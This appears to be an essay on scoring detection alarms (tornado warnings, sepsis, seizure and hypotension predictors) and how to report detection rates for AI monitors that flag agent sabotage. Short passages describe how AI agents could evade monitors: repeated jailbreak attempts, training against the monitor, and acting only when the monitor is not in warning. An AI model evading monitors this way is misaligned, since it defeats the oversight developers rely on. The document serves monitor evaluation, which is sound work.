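On 27 April 2011, a storm crossed Alabama and produced two violent, long-lived tornadoes that hit Tuscaloosa and Birmingham. Forecasters issued six tornado warnings for it over 4 hours and 22 minutes. Every warning contained a tornado and both tornadoes had warnings, so there were no misses and no false alarms. Measured by minute, the warnings covered 184 of the 186 tornado minutes, and the other two fell in a gap between warnings.

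*Creating Verification Numbers Part 2* (2011), from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, scores the same warnings on a grid. It divides the map into one-kilometre squares and scores each square once a minute. A warned square is a hit if it lies within a set distance of the tornado at that minute, and a false alarm if it doesn't. An unwarned square within that distance is a miss.

| Scoring method | Probability of detection | False-alarm ratio | CSI |
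|---|---|---|---|
| Official, whole tornadoes and warnings | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Grid, within 5 km | 98.9% | 99.2% | 0.009 |
| Grid, within 10 km | 97.0% | 91.4% | 0.086 |

The two grid results are inconsistent. Doubling the distance quadruples the area around the tornado, so the share of warned squares that are hits could rise from 0.85% to at most about 3.4%, not to 8.6%. At least one false-alarm ratio must be wrong, but either way, the tornado was more than 10 km away from over 90% of the warned squares, counted minute by minute.

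This method is too harsh on forecasters. People 30 km ahead of a tornado need a warning before it arrives, but the grid counts every minute of that notice as a false alarm. Forecasters also can't predict the exact path, so they have to warn some places the tornado will miss.

NSSL also tried every distance from 1 to 100 km and found the best combined scores at about 25 to 30 km. This probably reflects the width of the warnings issued that day rather than the distance at which people need a warning. Choosing the hit window with the best score could mislead an AI developer in the same way, since that window might depend mostly on the spacing of the monitor's alerts.

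### False-alarm area and time

Stumpf and colleagues solve the problem of advance notice by tracking each location over time. Suppose a warning is in force from 3:00 to 3:45, and a tornado is within 5 km of a farm from 3:20 to 3:26. The farm gets a lead time of 20 minutes and a "departure time" of 19 minutes, which is how long the warning continued after the danger had passed. A village in the same warning polygon gets a false-alarm time of 45 minutes if the tornado never comes within 5 km of it.

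The false-alarm area is the number of square kilometres that had a warning but no tornado nearby. Forecasters now score better if they draw a smaller polygon around the same path or cancel a warning promptly. The average lead time excludes places where a tornado arrived without a warning, instead of counting them as zero, which would lower the average.

For an AI monitor that flags finished transcripts, the closest equivalent is the amount of harmless material a reviewer has to read. If a run has 400 steps and ten of them are sabotage, an alert on the whole run makes the reviewer read 390 harmless steps. An alert on a 20-step stretch that contains all the sabotage makes the reviewer read only ten harmless steps. The any-alert rule counts either alert as one hit.

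### Lead time for a late warning

The official lead time can be positive even when forecasters issue the warning after the tornado touches down. Bewley and colleagues describe a 16-minute tornado near Dallas and Fort Worth in December 2022. The warning came seven minutes after touchdown, but the official lead time is 2.65 minutes. This figure is an average over 17 positions along the tornado's path, one for each minute, including both ends. The first seven count as zero, and the other ten have lead times of 0 to 9 minutes, so the average is 45 ÷ 17 = 2.65.

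The average reflects some real warning, since people near the end of the path got several minutes' notice, but it doesn't match the public definition of lead time. *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*, published by the Weather Service's parent agency, NOAA, defines lead time as the difference between the time of the warning and the time the tornado occurred. That wording describes the agency's earlier method, which gives this tornado a lead time of zero. Under the convention used for AI monitors, in which late alerts have negative lead times, it would be −7 minutes.

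Bewley and colleagues found the same mismatch in every budget submission to Congress since fiscal year 2008. In the data since 2017, the method actually used raised the average lead time by 0.85 minutes, or 12%. It also produces longer lead times for long-lived tornadoes. If a warning covers the whole tornado, each extra minute on the ground adds half a minute to the average, even if the forecasters did nothing differently.

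### The record from 1986 to 2016

Changes in the official rules make the published scores hard to compare over time. Brooks and Correia therefore applied one rule to all warnings from 1986 to 2016, counting a tornado as detected only if forecasters had issued the warning before it began.

By this rule, the detection rate rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011. Until 2007, the official rule also counted warnings issued while the tornado was already on the ground, which would make the rates 34% and 79%. Brooks and Correia point out that a system that detected every tornado only after it had formed would score 100% under the old rule.

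The official average lead time also rose over this period because forecasters warned of more tornadoes in advance, not because they issued warnings earlier. Tornadoes with an advance warning had an average lead time of about 18.8 minutes throughout. The official average counted every other tornado as zero, so it was roughly 18.8 minutes multiplied by the share warned in advance. This gives 4.9 minutes at 26% and 13.2 minutes at 70%.

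In 2012 the scores changed abruptly. The default length of a warning fell from 45 to 30 minutes, and warnings were on average about four minutes shorter than expected from the earlier trend. From 2013 to 2016, forecasters warned in advance of only about half of all tornadoes. The average lead time of advance warnings fell to 15.6 minutes for 2012 to 2016. But the false-alarm ratio improved.

### Separating skill from the threshold

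To find out whether forecasters had become worse at recognising tornadoes, Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory. The theory assumes that a forecaster sums up the evidence for a tornado as a single number. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to have higher numbers than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal width, two quantities determine the scores:

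- Skill, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations.
- The threshold is the amount of evidence at which the forecaster issues a warning.

Better radar or better science can increase d′. A forecaster who demands more evidence raises the threshold, which reduces false alarms and detections together. For example, suppose d′ is 1.3 and one in ten of the storms that forecasters consider produces a tornado. Measuring the threshold from the centre of the curve for storms without tornadoes gives:

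| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 21% | 73% |
| 1.3 | 50% | 10% | 64% |

The forecaster is equally skilled in both rows, with an AUROC of 0.82 in each. Reducing the false-alarm ratio by about ten percentage points lowers the detection rate by almost twice as many. Brooks and Correia calculate a similar trade-off for the Weather Service's position before 2012.

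In the paper's plot of actual scores, the years after 2011 lie along the same line of constant skill as the years just before, but at a higher threshold for issuing warnings. The paper links the change to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one in Joplin, Missouri. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which didn't face the same pressure, show little or no change in 2012.

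The shorter warnings also contributed to the fall in detection and lead time, and the two causes are hard to separate. But a shorter warning leaves less time for a tornado to verify it, so shorter warnings alone should have raised the false-alarm ratio. The ratio fell instead, which supports the explanation that forecasters demanded more evidence.

The finding that skill stayed constant depends on an assumption about how often forecasters were right not to issue a warning. Brooks and Correia had to choose how many tornado-free situations forecasters had considered, and they assumed nine for every tornado. They say this number is arbitrary but doesn't affect the overall pattern. They also knew of no estimate of how much harm misses and false alarms cause, so they couldn't tell whether the new threshold was better or worse than the old one.

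### Missed targets

Bewley and colleagues evaluated data up to fiscal year 2022 in a report that the Commerce Department's inspector general published on 8 July 2025. The Weather Service had missed its detection and lead-time targets since fiscal year 2011 but had met its false-alarm target in 9 of the last 12 years. This pattern is consistent with a higher threshold for issuing warnings, although Bewley and colleagues could not establish what caused the decline.

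The average also hides better results for the most dangerous tornadoes. About 97% of tornadoes since 2008 rated below EF3 on the damage scale, which runs from EF0 to EF5. For tornadoes rated EF3 or higher, the Weather Service has met the 13-minute lead-time target since 2008. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, likewise criticise targets that stay the same regardless of a tornado's intensity. A single detection rate for an AI monitor can also hide whether the monitor is better or worse at catching serious sabotage than minor misbehaviour.

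None of the three targets measures whether warnings save lives. Bewley and colleagues recommended adding measures of deaths and economic losses. NOAA agreed only in part, because fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone and most damage to buildings would happen with or without a warning.

### What carries over to AI monitors

AI developers could likewise publish their definitions, but the lead-time mistake shows that a definition alone isn't enough. Bewley and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the public definition with an internal guidance document, and measured its effect using data on individual warnings and tornadoes. Nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate Auto-review's 96.1% under a different rule, because the company hasn't published where in each run the reviewer rejected an action.

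Fixed targets are also useful for AI monitors, because a developer who sets them before a test can't later choose whichever measure looks best. Brooks and Correia argue that targets for detection and false alarms should be set together, since changing the warning threshold affects both. A suitable target for an AI monitor would be a minimum detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate per run.

Long-term records of scores are harder to reproduce for AI monitors. Tornadoes in 2016 were much like tornadoes in 1986, so a change in the scores is evidence about the forecasters' skill. AI agents change from one release to the next, and a monitor's detection rate can fall because the agents behave differently. A developer can test each new monitor on the same stored agent runs to see whether it has improved, but this doesn't show how well it works on newer agents.

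Tornado forecasters also learn about most of their misses, because spotters and damage surveys find tornadoes that had no warning. Some tornadoes still go unreported, which can make a correct warning count as a false alarm or leave a miss uncounted. Finley already complained that more than 800 reporting stations were too few. The problem is much worse for AI monitors, because successful sabotage may leave no visible damage and the monitor may be the developer's main way of finding it.

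A tornado also can't change its behaviour to avoid a warning, but attackers can try many versions of a jailbreak until one gets past the monitor. Training an agent against a monitor can also teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. A detection rate measured before such adaptation may overstate how much the monitor catches afterwards, even if the developer followed every scoring rule.

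A tornado warning doesn't affect whether the tornado occurs, so forecasters can check later whether they were right. But a monitor that blocks an action prevents the event that would have confirmed its alert. Developers can avoid this problem in tests by recording the alerts and letting the agent continue inside a sandbox. In real use, they have to judge a blocked action by what the agent was trying to do.

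## How hospitals score sepsis and seizure alarms

A hospital alarm, like an AI monitor's alert, can change the outcome used to judge whether it was correct. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of US hospitals look for it with the Epic Sepsis Model, a program from the health-records company Epic Systems. The program uses data such as laboratory results to score each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and it alerts staff if the score reaches the hospital's threshold.

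### One alarm, four detection rates

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 of the model on 145,885 visits to two hospitals in Houston. Patients had sepsis in 5,433 visits. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits, including 2,253 with sepsis.

The paper has one table that counts an alert at any point in the visit as a hit, and another that requires sepsis to begin within six hours of the alert. Its numbers support four different detection rates:

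| Hit rule | Hits | Sepsis cases counted | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert in the visit | 2,253 | 5,433 | 41.5% | 31.4% |
| Six hours, as published | 550 | 3,730 | 14.7% | 7.7% (7.6% in the paper) |
| Six hours, same hits, all sepsis cases | 550 | 5,433 | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| Six hours, with the count from the paper's timing analysis | 1,126 | 5,433 | 20.7% | 15.7% |

The published six-hour detection rate of 14.7% leaves out 1,703 patients who had sepsis and got an alert outside the six-hour window. Ostermayer and colleagues moved them to the "not sepsis" column, where they count as false alarms. They should count as misses in a detection rate, which lowers it to 10.1%. The last row comes from a separate passage, which gives 1,126 patients with an alert up to six hours before onset, about twice the 550 in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

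The timing of alerts is poor under any of these counts. Half of the alerts on sepsis patients came after onset, and the median lead time was zero. An alert appears only when someone opens the patient's chart, so a late alert can mean either that the score rose late or that nobody opened the chart sooner.

Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated a random alert with a similar false-alarm rate. It caught 1.3% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the program, so the program does better than chance. The researchers emphasise that about 98% of patients without an alert were free of sepsis in both cases, but that percentage is a poor measure of any alarm for a rare condition.

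### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic Systems released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. About 3.3% of the visits involved sepsis. They ignored every score after sepsis onset, so a late alert could not count as a hit. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

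For the other results, Wong and colleagues set the threshold in each health system so that the program caught 60% of cases. Because they chose the detection rate, the programs' performance has to be judged by their false alarms. Between 4% and 17% of patients without sepsis got an alert, and precision was between 13% and 26%. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so one hospital can't safely copy another's.

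The 60% detection rate also leaves out some early cases. The program's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and Epic recommends ignoring them. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases in one health system and 30.1% in another. Counting them as misses would lower the rate from 60% to between 42% and 54%, depending on the health system.

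### Patient-level and prediction-level scoring

A patient who stays for a week gets 672 scores. Patient-level scoring reduces them to one result, usually by taking the highest score. Prediction-level scoring treats each of the 672 as a separate prediction and checks whether sepsis followed within a set time. Wong and colleagues did both with the same thresholds. The ranges cover the four health systems:

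| What counts once | Sepsis must begin | AUROC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visit | At any time after the alert | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| A prediction | Within 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 25–44% | 2–4% |
| A prediction | Within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 22–42% | 3–5% |
| A prediction | During the stay | 0.72–0.83 | 19–31% | 13–26% |

Widening the window raises the detection rate when each event counts once, but lowers it when each prediction is scored separately. With separate scoring, the program has to flag every prediction inside the window, and the added ones are further from the onset and harder to recognise.

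Wong and colleagues conclude that a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. That overstates the work somewhat, because the figures count flagged scores, and one patient can have several within an hour. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced their number, but precision stayed low.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between the two methods. On 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis, version 2 of the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level. Precision fell from 14.5% (about 6 false alerts for every correct one) to 4% (about 24).

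They attribute part of the gap to unequal time windows. The patient-level method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but the highest score in the whole stay for patients without it. Suppose a patient triggers a false alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday. The method ignores the Monday alert, but would have counted it as a false alarm if the patient had never developed sepsis.

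The unequal windows can also lower the program's score, because a long stay without sepsis gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. In these hospitals, though, half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so their windows were shorter than eight hours. And 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, which left little time for earlier alerts to go uncounted.

Tuttle and colleagues' averaging method probably also explains some of the gap. Starting two hours after admission, they calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and took the weighted average. This compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, so higher scores early on, when most sepsis begins, don't in themselves raise the program's AUROC. They also used the version without local tuning, while all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned theirs.

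When Tuttle and colleagues muted the program for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. Early false alerts had silenced the program just before the sepsis began. This scoring may be too harsh, because it treats a patient whose alerts are muted like one who never caused concern, although the staff would already have received a warning.

### One chosen moment per patient

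Some researchers test a program at a single moment in each patient's stay. Yu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, built a program to predict sepsis six hours ahead, tested it this way, and measured an AUROC of 0.862. For patients with sepsis, they used the data available six hours before onset. For the others, they picked a time that depended on the length of the stay. The time since admission was the program's most important input. They interpret this as a sign that long stays increase the risk of sepsis, but the program may also have learned how they chose the times.

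They then ran the program every hour on 17,441 stays, as a hospital would. It alerted on 388 of the 557 patients with sepsis (69.7%) and on 3,144 others. Its precision depends on what has to follow an alert:

| What has to follow the alert | Correct alerts out of 3,532 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis at any time | 388 | 11.0% |
| Sepsis within 48 hours | 245 | 6.9% |
| Sepsis, a related test or treatment, intensive care or death within 48 hours | 1,028 | 29.1% |

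The 48-hour limit also lowers the detection rate, from 69.7% to 44%. The abstract reports the 29.1% figure and makes clear that it includes interventions. Most of those 1,028 patients had only a test for infection or a course of treatment, and many of those tests presumably found nothing serious.

### Alarms that follow the doctor's suspicion

An alarm helps only if it leads someone to act differently or sooner. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics and a blood culture already suspects an infection, so an alert an hour later adds little, even if it comes before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Version 1 of the Epic program used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because the doctor had already acted.

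Kamran and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 by evaluating sepsis predictions made before treatment began. Wong and colleagues list the Kamran paper among several studies in which version 1 was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. In the outside tests that Tuttle and colleagues cite, the AUROC of version 1 ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

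For version 2, Wong and colleagues moved the event forward to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), if that came before the formal onset:

| Health system | AUROC before onset | AUROC before first order | Median lead before onset | Median lead before first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
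| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC hardly changes, but in Oregon the median lead time falls by two thirds. About a quarter of the correct alerts there gave the doctor no advance notice. Yu, Gupta and colleagues were stricter and excluded patients who had received antibiotics or had a culture taken in the previous 48 hours.

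The doctor's suspicion also affects which patients count as having sepsis, because all of these studies count a patient only if staff ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alarm could help most with patients whose infection nobody recognised, but the studies put these patients in the group without sepsis and count a correct alert as a false alarm.

An alert can also cause a patient to be counted as a hit, because the culture and antibiotics that staff order in response meet part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the share of patients with sepsis after hospitals switched to version 2, which makes a large effect unlikely, although version 1 had already been alerting staff. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because the program in their hospitals ran without alerting staff.

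### Scoring rules for seizure warnings

Researchers who predict epileptic seizures have rules for alarms that come too early or too late. Their programs usually read an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Two periods determine whether an alarm is correct:

- The seizure prediction horizon is the minimum notice the patient needs, for example to take medication or sit down.
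- The seizure occurrence period follows the horizon, and the seizure has to begin during it.

*Random Forest classifier for EEG-based seizure prediction* (Ben Messaoud and Chavez, 2020) uses a horizon of 5 minutes and an occurrence period of 30 minutes. An alarm at 2:00 is correct if a seizure begins between 2:05 and 2:35. If the seizure begins at 2:03, the alarm counts as false because the patient had too little time to react. The program can't raise another alarm until 2:35 or until a seizure occurs.

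They then compare the program with a random predictor that raises alarms at the program's false-alarm rate. Its chance of catching any one seizure is

P = 1 − exp(−false-alarm rate × occurrence period),

which is the chance hit rate for continuous time. A binomial test then gives the probability that the random predictor would catch at least as many seizures as the program did. One of their patients had five seizures, of which the program predicted four, and 0.329 false alarms per hour:

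1. The occurrence period is half an hour, so P = 1 − exp(−0.329 × 0.5) = 15.2%.
2. The chance of catching exactly four of five seizures is 5 × 0.152⁴ × 0.848 = 0.22%.
3. The chance of catching all five is 0.152⁵ = 0.01%.
4. The chance of catching at least four is therefore about 0.23%, far below the usual 5% limit.

The value printed in the paper for this patient is ten times smaller and doesn't follow from its formula, but the conclusion is the same. The length of the occurrence period matters much more. If the program had needed a two-hour period to achieve the same counts, P would be 48%. The random predictor would then catch at least four seizures 17% of the time, so a detection rate of 80% would be weak evidence of skill.

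Across all 20 patients and 103 seizures, the program predicted 82% of seizures with 0.08 false alarms per hour. Choosing separate settings for each patient raised the prediction rate to 89% and lowered false alarms to 0.03 per hour. But Ben Messaoud and Chavez picked the best settings after seeing the results on the same recordings, so the improvement may not hold for new seizures.

### Time spent in warning

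A false-alarm rate per hour can hide how long each warning lasts. The 2017 paper *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals* tests one method with three window lengths. Its rules merge false alarms that fall within the same window, so the false-alarm rate can drop just because the window is longer. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates:

| Window | Seizures predicted | False alarms per hour | Random hits by the formula | Time in false warning, at most |
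|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 81% | 0.47 | 37% | 47% |
| 90 minutes | 87% | 0.40 | 45% | 60% |
| 120 minutes | 89% | 0.39 | 54% | 78% |

The longest window has the best detection rate and the lowest false-alarm rate, but it could keep a patient in false warning for up to 78% of the time between seizures. The formula gives a random hit rate of only 54% because it assumes that random alarms often overlap, but merged alarms don't overlap, so they cover more time. A random predictor that spent 78% of the time in warning would catch 78% of seizures. That would make the method's corrected score 0.50 for the longest window, compared with 0.64 for the shortest.

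Reporting the time in warning avoids this problem. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* (Rasheed, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) describes a portable system that predicted 69% of seizures while spending 27% of the time in warning. A random predictor with the same time in warning would catch 27%, so the system did 42 percentage points better, and its corrected score is 0.58.

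The choice of random predictor can decide whether a result is significant, especially when a patient has few seizures. *Data Augmentation for Seizure Prediction with Generative Diffusion Model* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which a program predicted all three of a patient's seizures, with 0.4 false alarms per hour. The paper reports a 19.9% probability of doing as well by chance, which implies that its random predictor would have a 58% chance of catching each seizure. The formula based on the false-alarm rate gives an 18% chance for each seizure and 0.6% for all three.

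Another option is to keep the alarms fixed and randomise the seizure times. *Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device using long-short term memory deep learning* did this 100 times for each patient, preserving the number of seizures and the distribution of the intervals between them. This resembles shifting a monitor's alerts along a run.

Comparing a seizure predictor with even a fair random predictor doesn't help if the test leaves out the difficult periods. Ben Messaoud and Chavez criticise studies that compare the hour before a seizure only with recordings made at least four hours from any seizure. A real device would also have to work during the hours in between. One such study reports a detection rate of 99.6%.

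### The Hypotension Prediction Index

A similar gap led to a dispute about the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program that warns anaesthetists of low blood pressure during surgery. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the pressure wave in an artery. Hypotension means an average arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. According to the review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the developers reported a detection rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 8% five minutes before hypotension.

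Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) argue in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias* that the choice of negative examples inflated the index's reported performance. The developers took each negative example from the middle of a 30-minute period in which blood pressure stayed above 75 mmHg, but positive examples could have any pressure. In the test data, a reading below 75 mmHg therefore always meant that hypotension would follow.

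Suppose a hospital has 100 readings taken five minutes before hypotension, 60 of them below 75, and 1,000 ordinary readings, 150 of them below 75. An alarm that fires below 75 has a detection rate of 60%, a false-alarm rate of 15% and a precision of 29%. If researchers remove the 150 low ordinary readings from the test, its false-alarm rate falls to zero and its precision rises to 100%. The index's published curve similarly shows a detection rate above 60% with almost no false alarms. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that the bias also affected training, so the index learned to follow little besides the current blood pressure. In an editorial in the same journal, Wijeysundera and colleagues (2022) called for validation studies without the selection bias.

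The index's developers argued that false alarms at pressures between 65 and 75 mmHg don't matter much and might even help, since the patient's pressure is already close to the limit. In an earlier comparison that Enevoldsen and Vistisen discuss, the index had an AUROC of 0.926 and blood pressure alone had 0.807, but they couldn't tell from the published methods why only the index's curve had the suspicious shape. In another study, which chose its negative examples in a way that avoids the bias, the index had an AUROC of 0.768, but that study included only 77 events.

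Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024), a team that includes employees of the manufacturer Edwards Lifesciences, acknowledge in *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* that the original test excluded the grey zone. They also reanalyse data from nine earlier studies with a second method. A related paper, *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (2024), compares the original analysis with one that starts from the index and looks forward in time. Starting from the alarms is the right approach because it counts every false alarm, not just those in selected periods.

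Scorers who look at what follows each alarm must still decide which events make it correct. In an analysis of 1,683 surgical patients, Davies and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if "haemodynamic instability" followed within 15 minutes, a category that includes low blood pressure and three other signs, such as low blood flow from the heart. In patients with an arterial line, 94.6% of alarms were correct at the usual threshold of 85 and 91.4% at a threshold of 50. Since lowering the threshold so far made little difference, instability was probably very common in these patients, and many random alarms would also have been correct.

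The most useful comparison is with an ordinary blood pressure alarm. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, tested both on 91 patients who had 448 episodes of hypotension. An alarm was correct only if it stayed on until the hypotension began:

| Alarm | Precision | Events missed | Average notice |
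|---|---|---|---|
| Index at least 85 for 40 seconds | 55.6% | 1.1% | 2.6 minutes |
| Index at least 85, immediate | 30.6% | 1.1% | 2.4 minutes |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg, immediate | 27.3% | 0.8% | 2.2 minutes |
| Pressure below 70 mmHg, immediate | 32.1% | 1.4% | 1.8 minutes |

The index looks much better than the pressure alarms in the first row, but most of that advantage comes from the 40-second delay. Without the delay, the index has about the same precision as a pressure alarm. When Rellum and colleagues added the delay to the pressure alarms, the differences largely disappeared. Their analysis was exploratory and covered one hospital, but it agrees with the title of a study of 100 patients, *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, which compared the index with a method based on blood pressure.

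The critics seem to be right that the original test overstated the index's accuracy, but the index may still be useful. Rellum and colleagues note that patients in randomised trials generally had less hypotension when doctors used the index and acted on enough of its alarms. Such trials show that acting on early alarms can help, but a trial against usual care can't show that doctors needed the index rather than a pressure alarm set slightly higher.

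### From patients to AI agents

The sepsis studies suggest also measuring the share of events that an AI monitor flags before anyone else notices a problem. OpenAI's comparison of its internal monitor with employees' reports is like testing a sepsis alarm on patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. The cases that only the monitor found, and the time between its alerts and the employees' reports, would be better evidence of its value. An alert also adds little if an automated safeguard has already caught the problem, such as when a failed software test has stopped an agent's work.

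The blood pressure comparison applies almost unchanged to AI monitors. A developer can test a new monitor and a simple rule, such as a search for suspicious commands, on the same runs. Both should have to meet the same conditions before raising an alert. If one needs three suspicious steps in a row and the other needs only one, a difference in precision may come from that requirement.

AI developers can also run experiments that hospitals can't. The hospitals Wong and colleagues studied depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so they couldn't silence both versions of the program to compare them. A developer can start an agent on the same task many times in a sandbox, showing the alerts in some runs and hiding them in others. Comparing the runs would show how often the alerts prevent harm and how often they interrupt useful work.

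Onset labels are uncertain in both medicine and AI monitoring, for different reasons. Doctors broadly agree on what sepsis is, but its recorded onset depends on when staff took measurements and ordered tests. A hospital that tests sooner will record an earlier onset for the same illness, which shortens the alarm's lead time. An AI agent's log records the exact time of every step, and disagreement is usually about which step was the first harmful one.

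Some false alarms may also be close calls. Müller, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Coherent False Seizure Prediction in Epilepsy, Coincidence or Providence?*, compared two very different seizure predictors and found that both often raised false alarms at the same times. The researchers suggest that the brain may have been in a high-risk state that didn't lead to a seizure. But the predictors may also share a flaw, and one patient's false alarms followed a daily rhythm. Similarly, two AI monitors that flag the same harmless run could have detected an agent that considered sabotage and decided against it, or both could have mistaken an unusual but innocent command for sabotage. Their agreement is a reason to inspect the run, but not to relabel it as sabotage.

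The random predictor carries over least well to AI agents that try to avoid detection. It assumes that the timing of events is unrelated to the timing of alarms, which is reasonable for seizures. If a monitor spends 27% of the time in warning, random warnings should catch about 27% of seizures. But an agent that can tell when the monitor is in warning could act only during the other 73% of the time and never get caught. Against such an agent, a monitor that beat the random predictor in testing could fall below the chance hit rate in use.

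## What a report of a detection rate should state

The invented monitor raised an alert in 184 of 200 sabotage runs, so its detection rate is 92% if an alert anywhere in the run counts. Suppose the first alert came before the sabotage began in 60 of those runs, in time to act on the sabotage in 90, and too late in 34. If a run counts as a detection only when its first alert came in time, the detection rate is 90 ÷ 200 = 45%.

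Suppose also that one run in 1,000 involves sabotage in real use. In a million runs, the monitor then flags 920 of the 1,000 that involve sabotage, 450 of them in time. It also flags 20% of the 999,000 clean runs, which adds 199,800 false alarms. Only 450 of the 200,720 flagged runs, about 0.2%, involve sabotage that the monitor flagged in time.

Bad timing is only a small part of why that share is low. If all 920 hits were timely, the share would rise only to 0.46%. If the false-alarm rate fell from 20% to 0.1% and the hits stayed the same, the share would rise to 23%. Readers can't calculate these figures from the 92% detection rate alone. They need nine pieces of information to calculate them and judge how far to trust them.

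### The event, the hit window and the scoring unit

A developer should define the event and its onset narrowly enough that two people reading the same run would usually mark the same step. The report should at least include a one-sentence definition of each, identify who or what labelled the runs, and give the share of runs on which two labellers agreed. If labellers often disagree about the step, the developer should score the alerts against both the earliest and the latest plausible onset.

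The hit rule should depend on what an alert is meant to do. If an alert stops the agent, the window should close at the last step where stopping it still prevents most of the harm. If an alert sends the transcript to a reviewer, the window can be the whole run. The report should give the first and last step of the window relative to the onset, whether only the first alert counts, and how the rule treats early alerts. The developer should choose the window before seeing the test results.

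A report should score hits and false alarms by the same unit, usually a run, because different units can make a monitor that alerts at random look skilful. It should give at least the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences, along with the typical lengths of the sabotage runs and the clean runs. A percentage alone is not enough, because readers can't recover the counts from it and need them to calculate the other common ratios.

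### The threshold, chance hits and workload

The developer should set the threshold on runs separate from the test and lock it before the test begins. The report should give the number of independent clean runs used, the intended false-alarm rate and the actual rate in the test. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 clean runs. A threshold can also go out of date, and the guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) include recalibrating thresholds on a regular schedule and after major system changes. A new version of the monitored agent is a major change, so the report should give the date and the agent's version with the detection rate.

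The report should state at least the share of event-free steps that raise an alert and the share of clean runs that do, to show how many hits could be luck. If the hit window is narrower than the whole run, the report should also state the hit rate after shifting the alerts at random.

Precision depends on prevalence, so a developer should report precision at three or more prevalences, including the one that seems most realistic. The developer should also state how many alerts each reviewer would have to handle in a week.

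### Examples and a simple comparator

A single detection rate does not show the mix of positives behind it. The report should give the number of positives and the detection rate for each source, such as natural misbehaviour, sabotage the agent was told to commit, and attacks designed by a red team. It should do the same for easy and hard cases. The measure of difficulty must not come from the monitor's own scores, since the monitor would then do well on the easy cases by definition. The time people need to find the sabotage is a better measure. The report should also state how many runs the developer excluded and why.

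A simple comparator, such as a keyword search or a cheap model with a one-line prompt, shows whether the monitor adds anything. The developer should test both on the same runs at the same false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags more runs will usually detect more. Sun and colleagues' tests of an evidence graph show why this matters. On SpecGAP, the graph clearly improved GPT-5.6 Luna's performance, raising detection from 64% to 76% and lowering false alarms from 28% to 22%. On SilentSwap, detection rose from 84% to 86%, but false alarms rose from 52% to 58%, and the chance-corrected score was 0.67 with or without the graph.

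A shared limit doesn't guarantee equal false-alarm rates. In Gao's test on high-stakes messages, both thresholds were set for a 10% limit, but the text monitor raised false alarms on 5.0% of clean messages and the monitor that combined text and activations did so on 2.3%. This difference somewhat favored the text monitor. The combined monitor still detected 7.6 percentage points more, though the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 22 points. At the 5% limit, the interval was 15 to 43 points, which is good evidence of a real advantage for the combined monitor.

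### Uncertainty and the number of attempts

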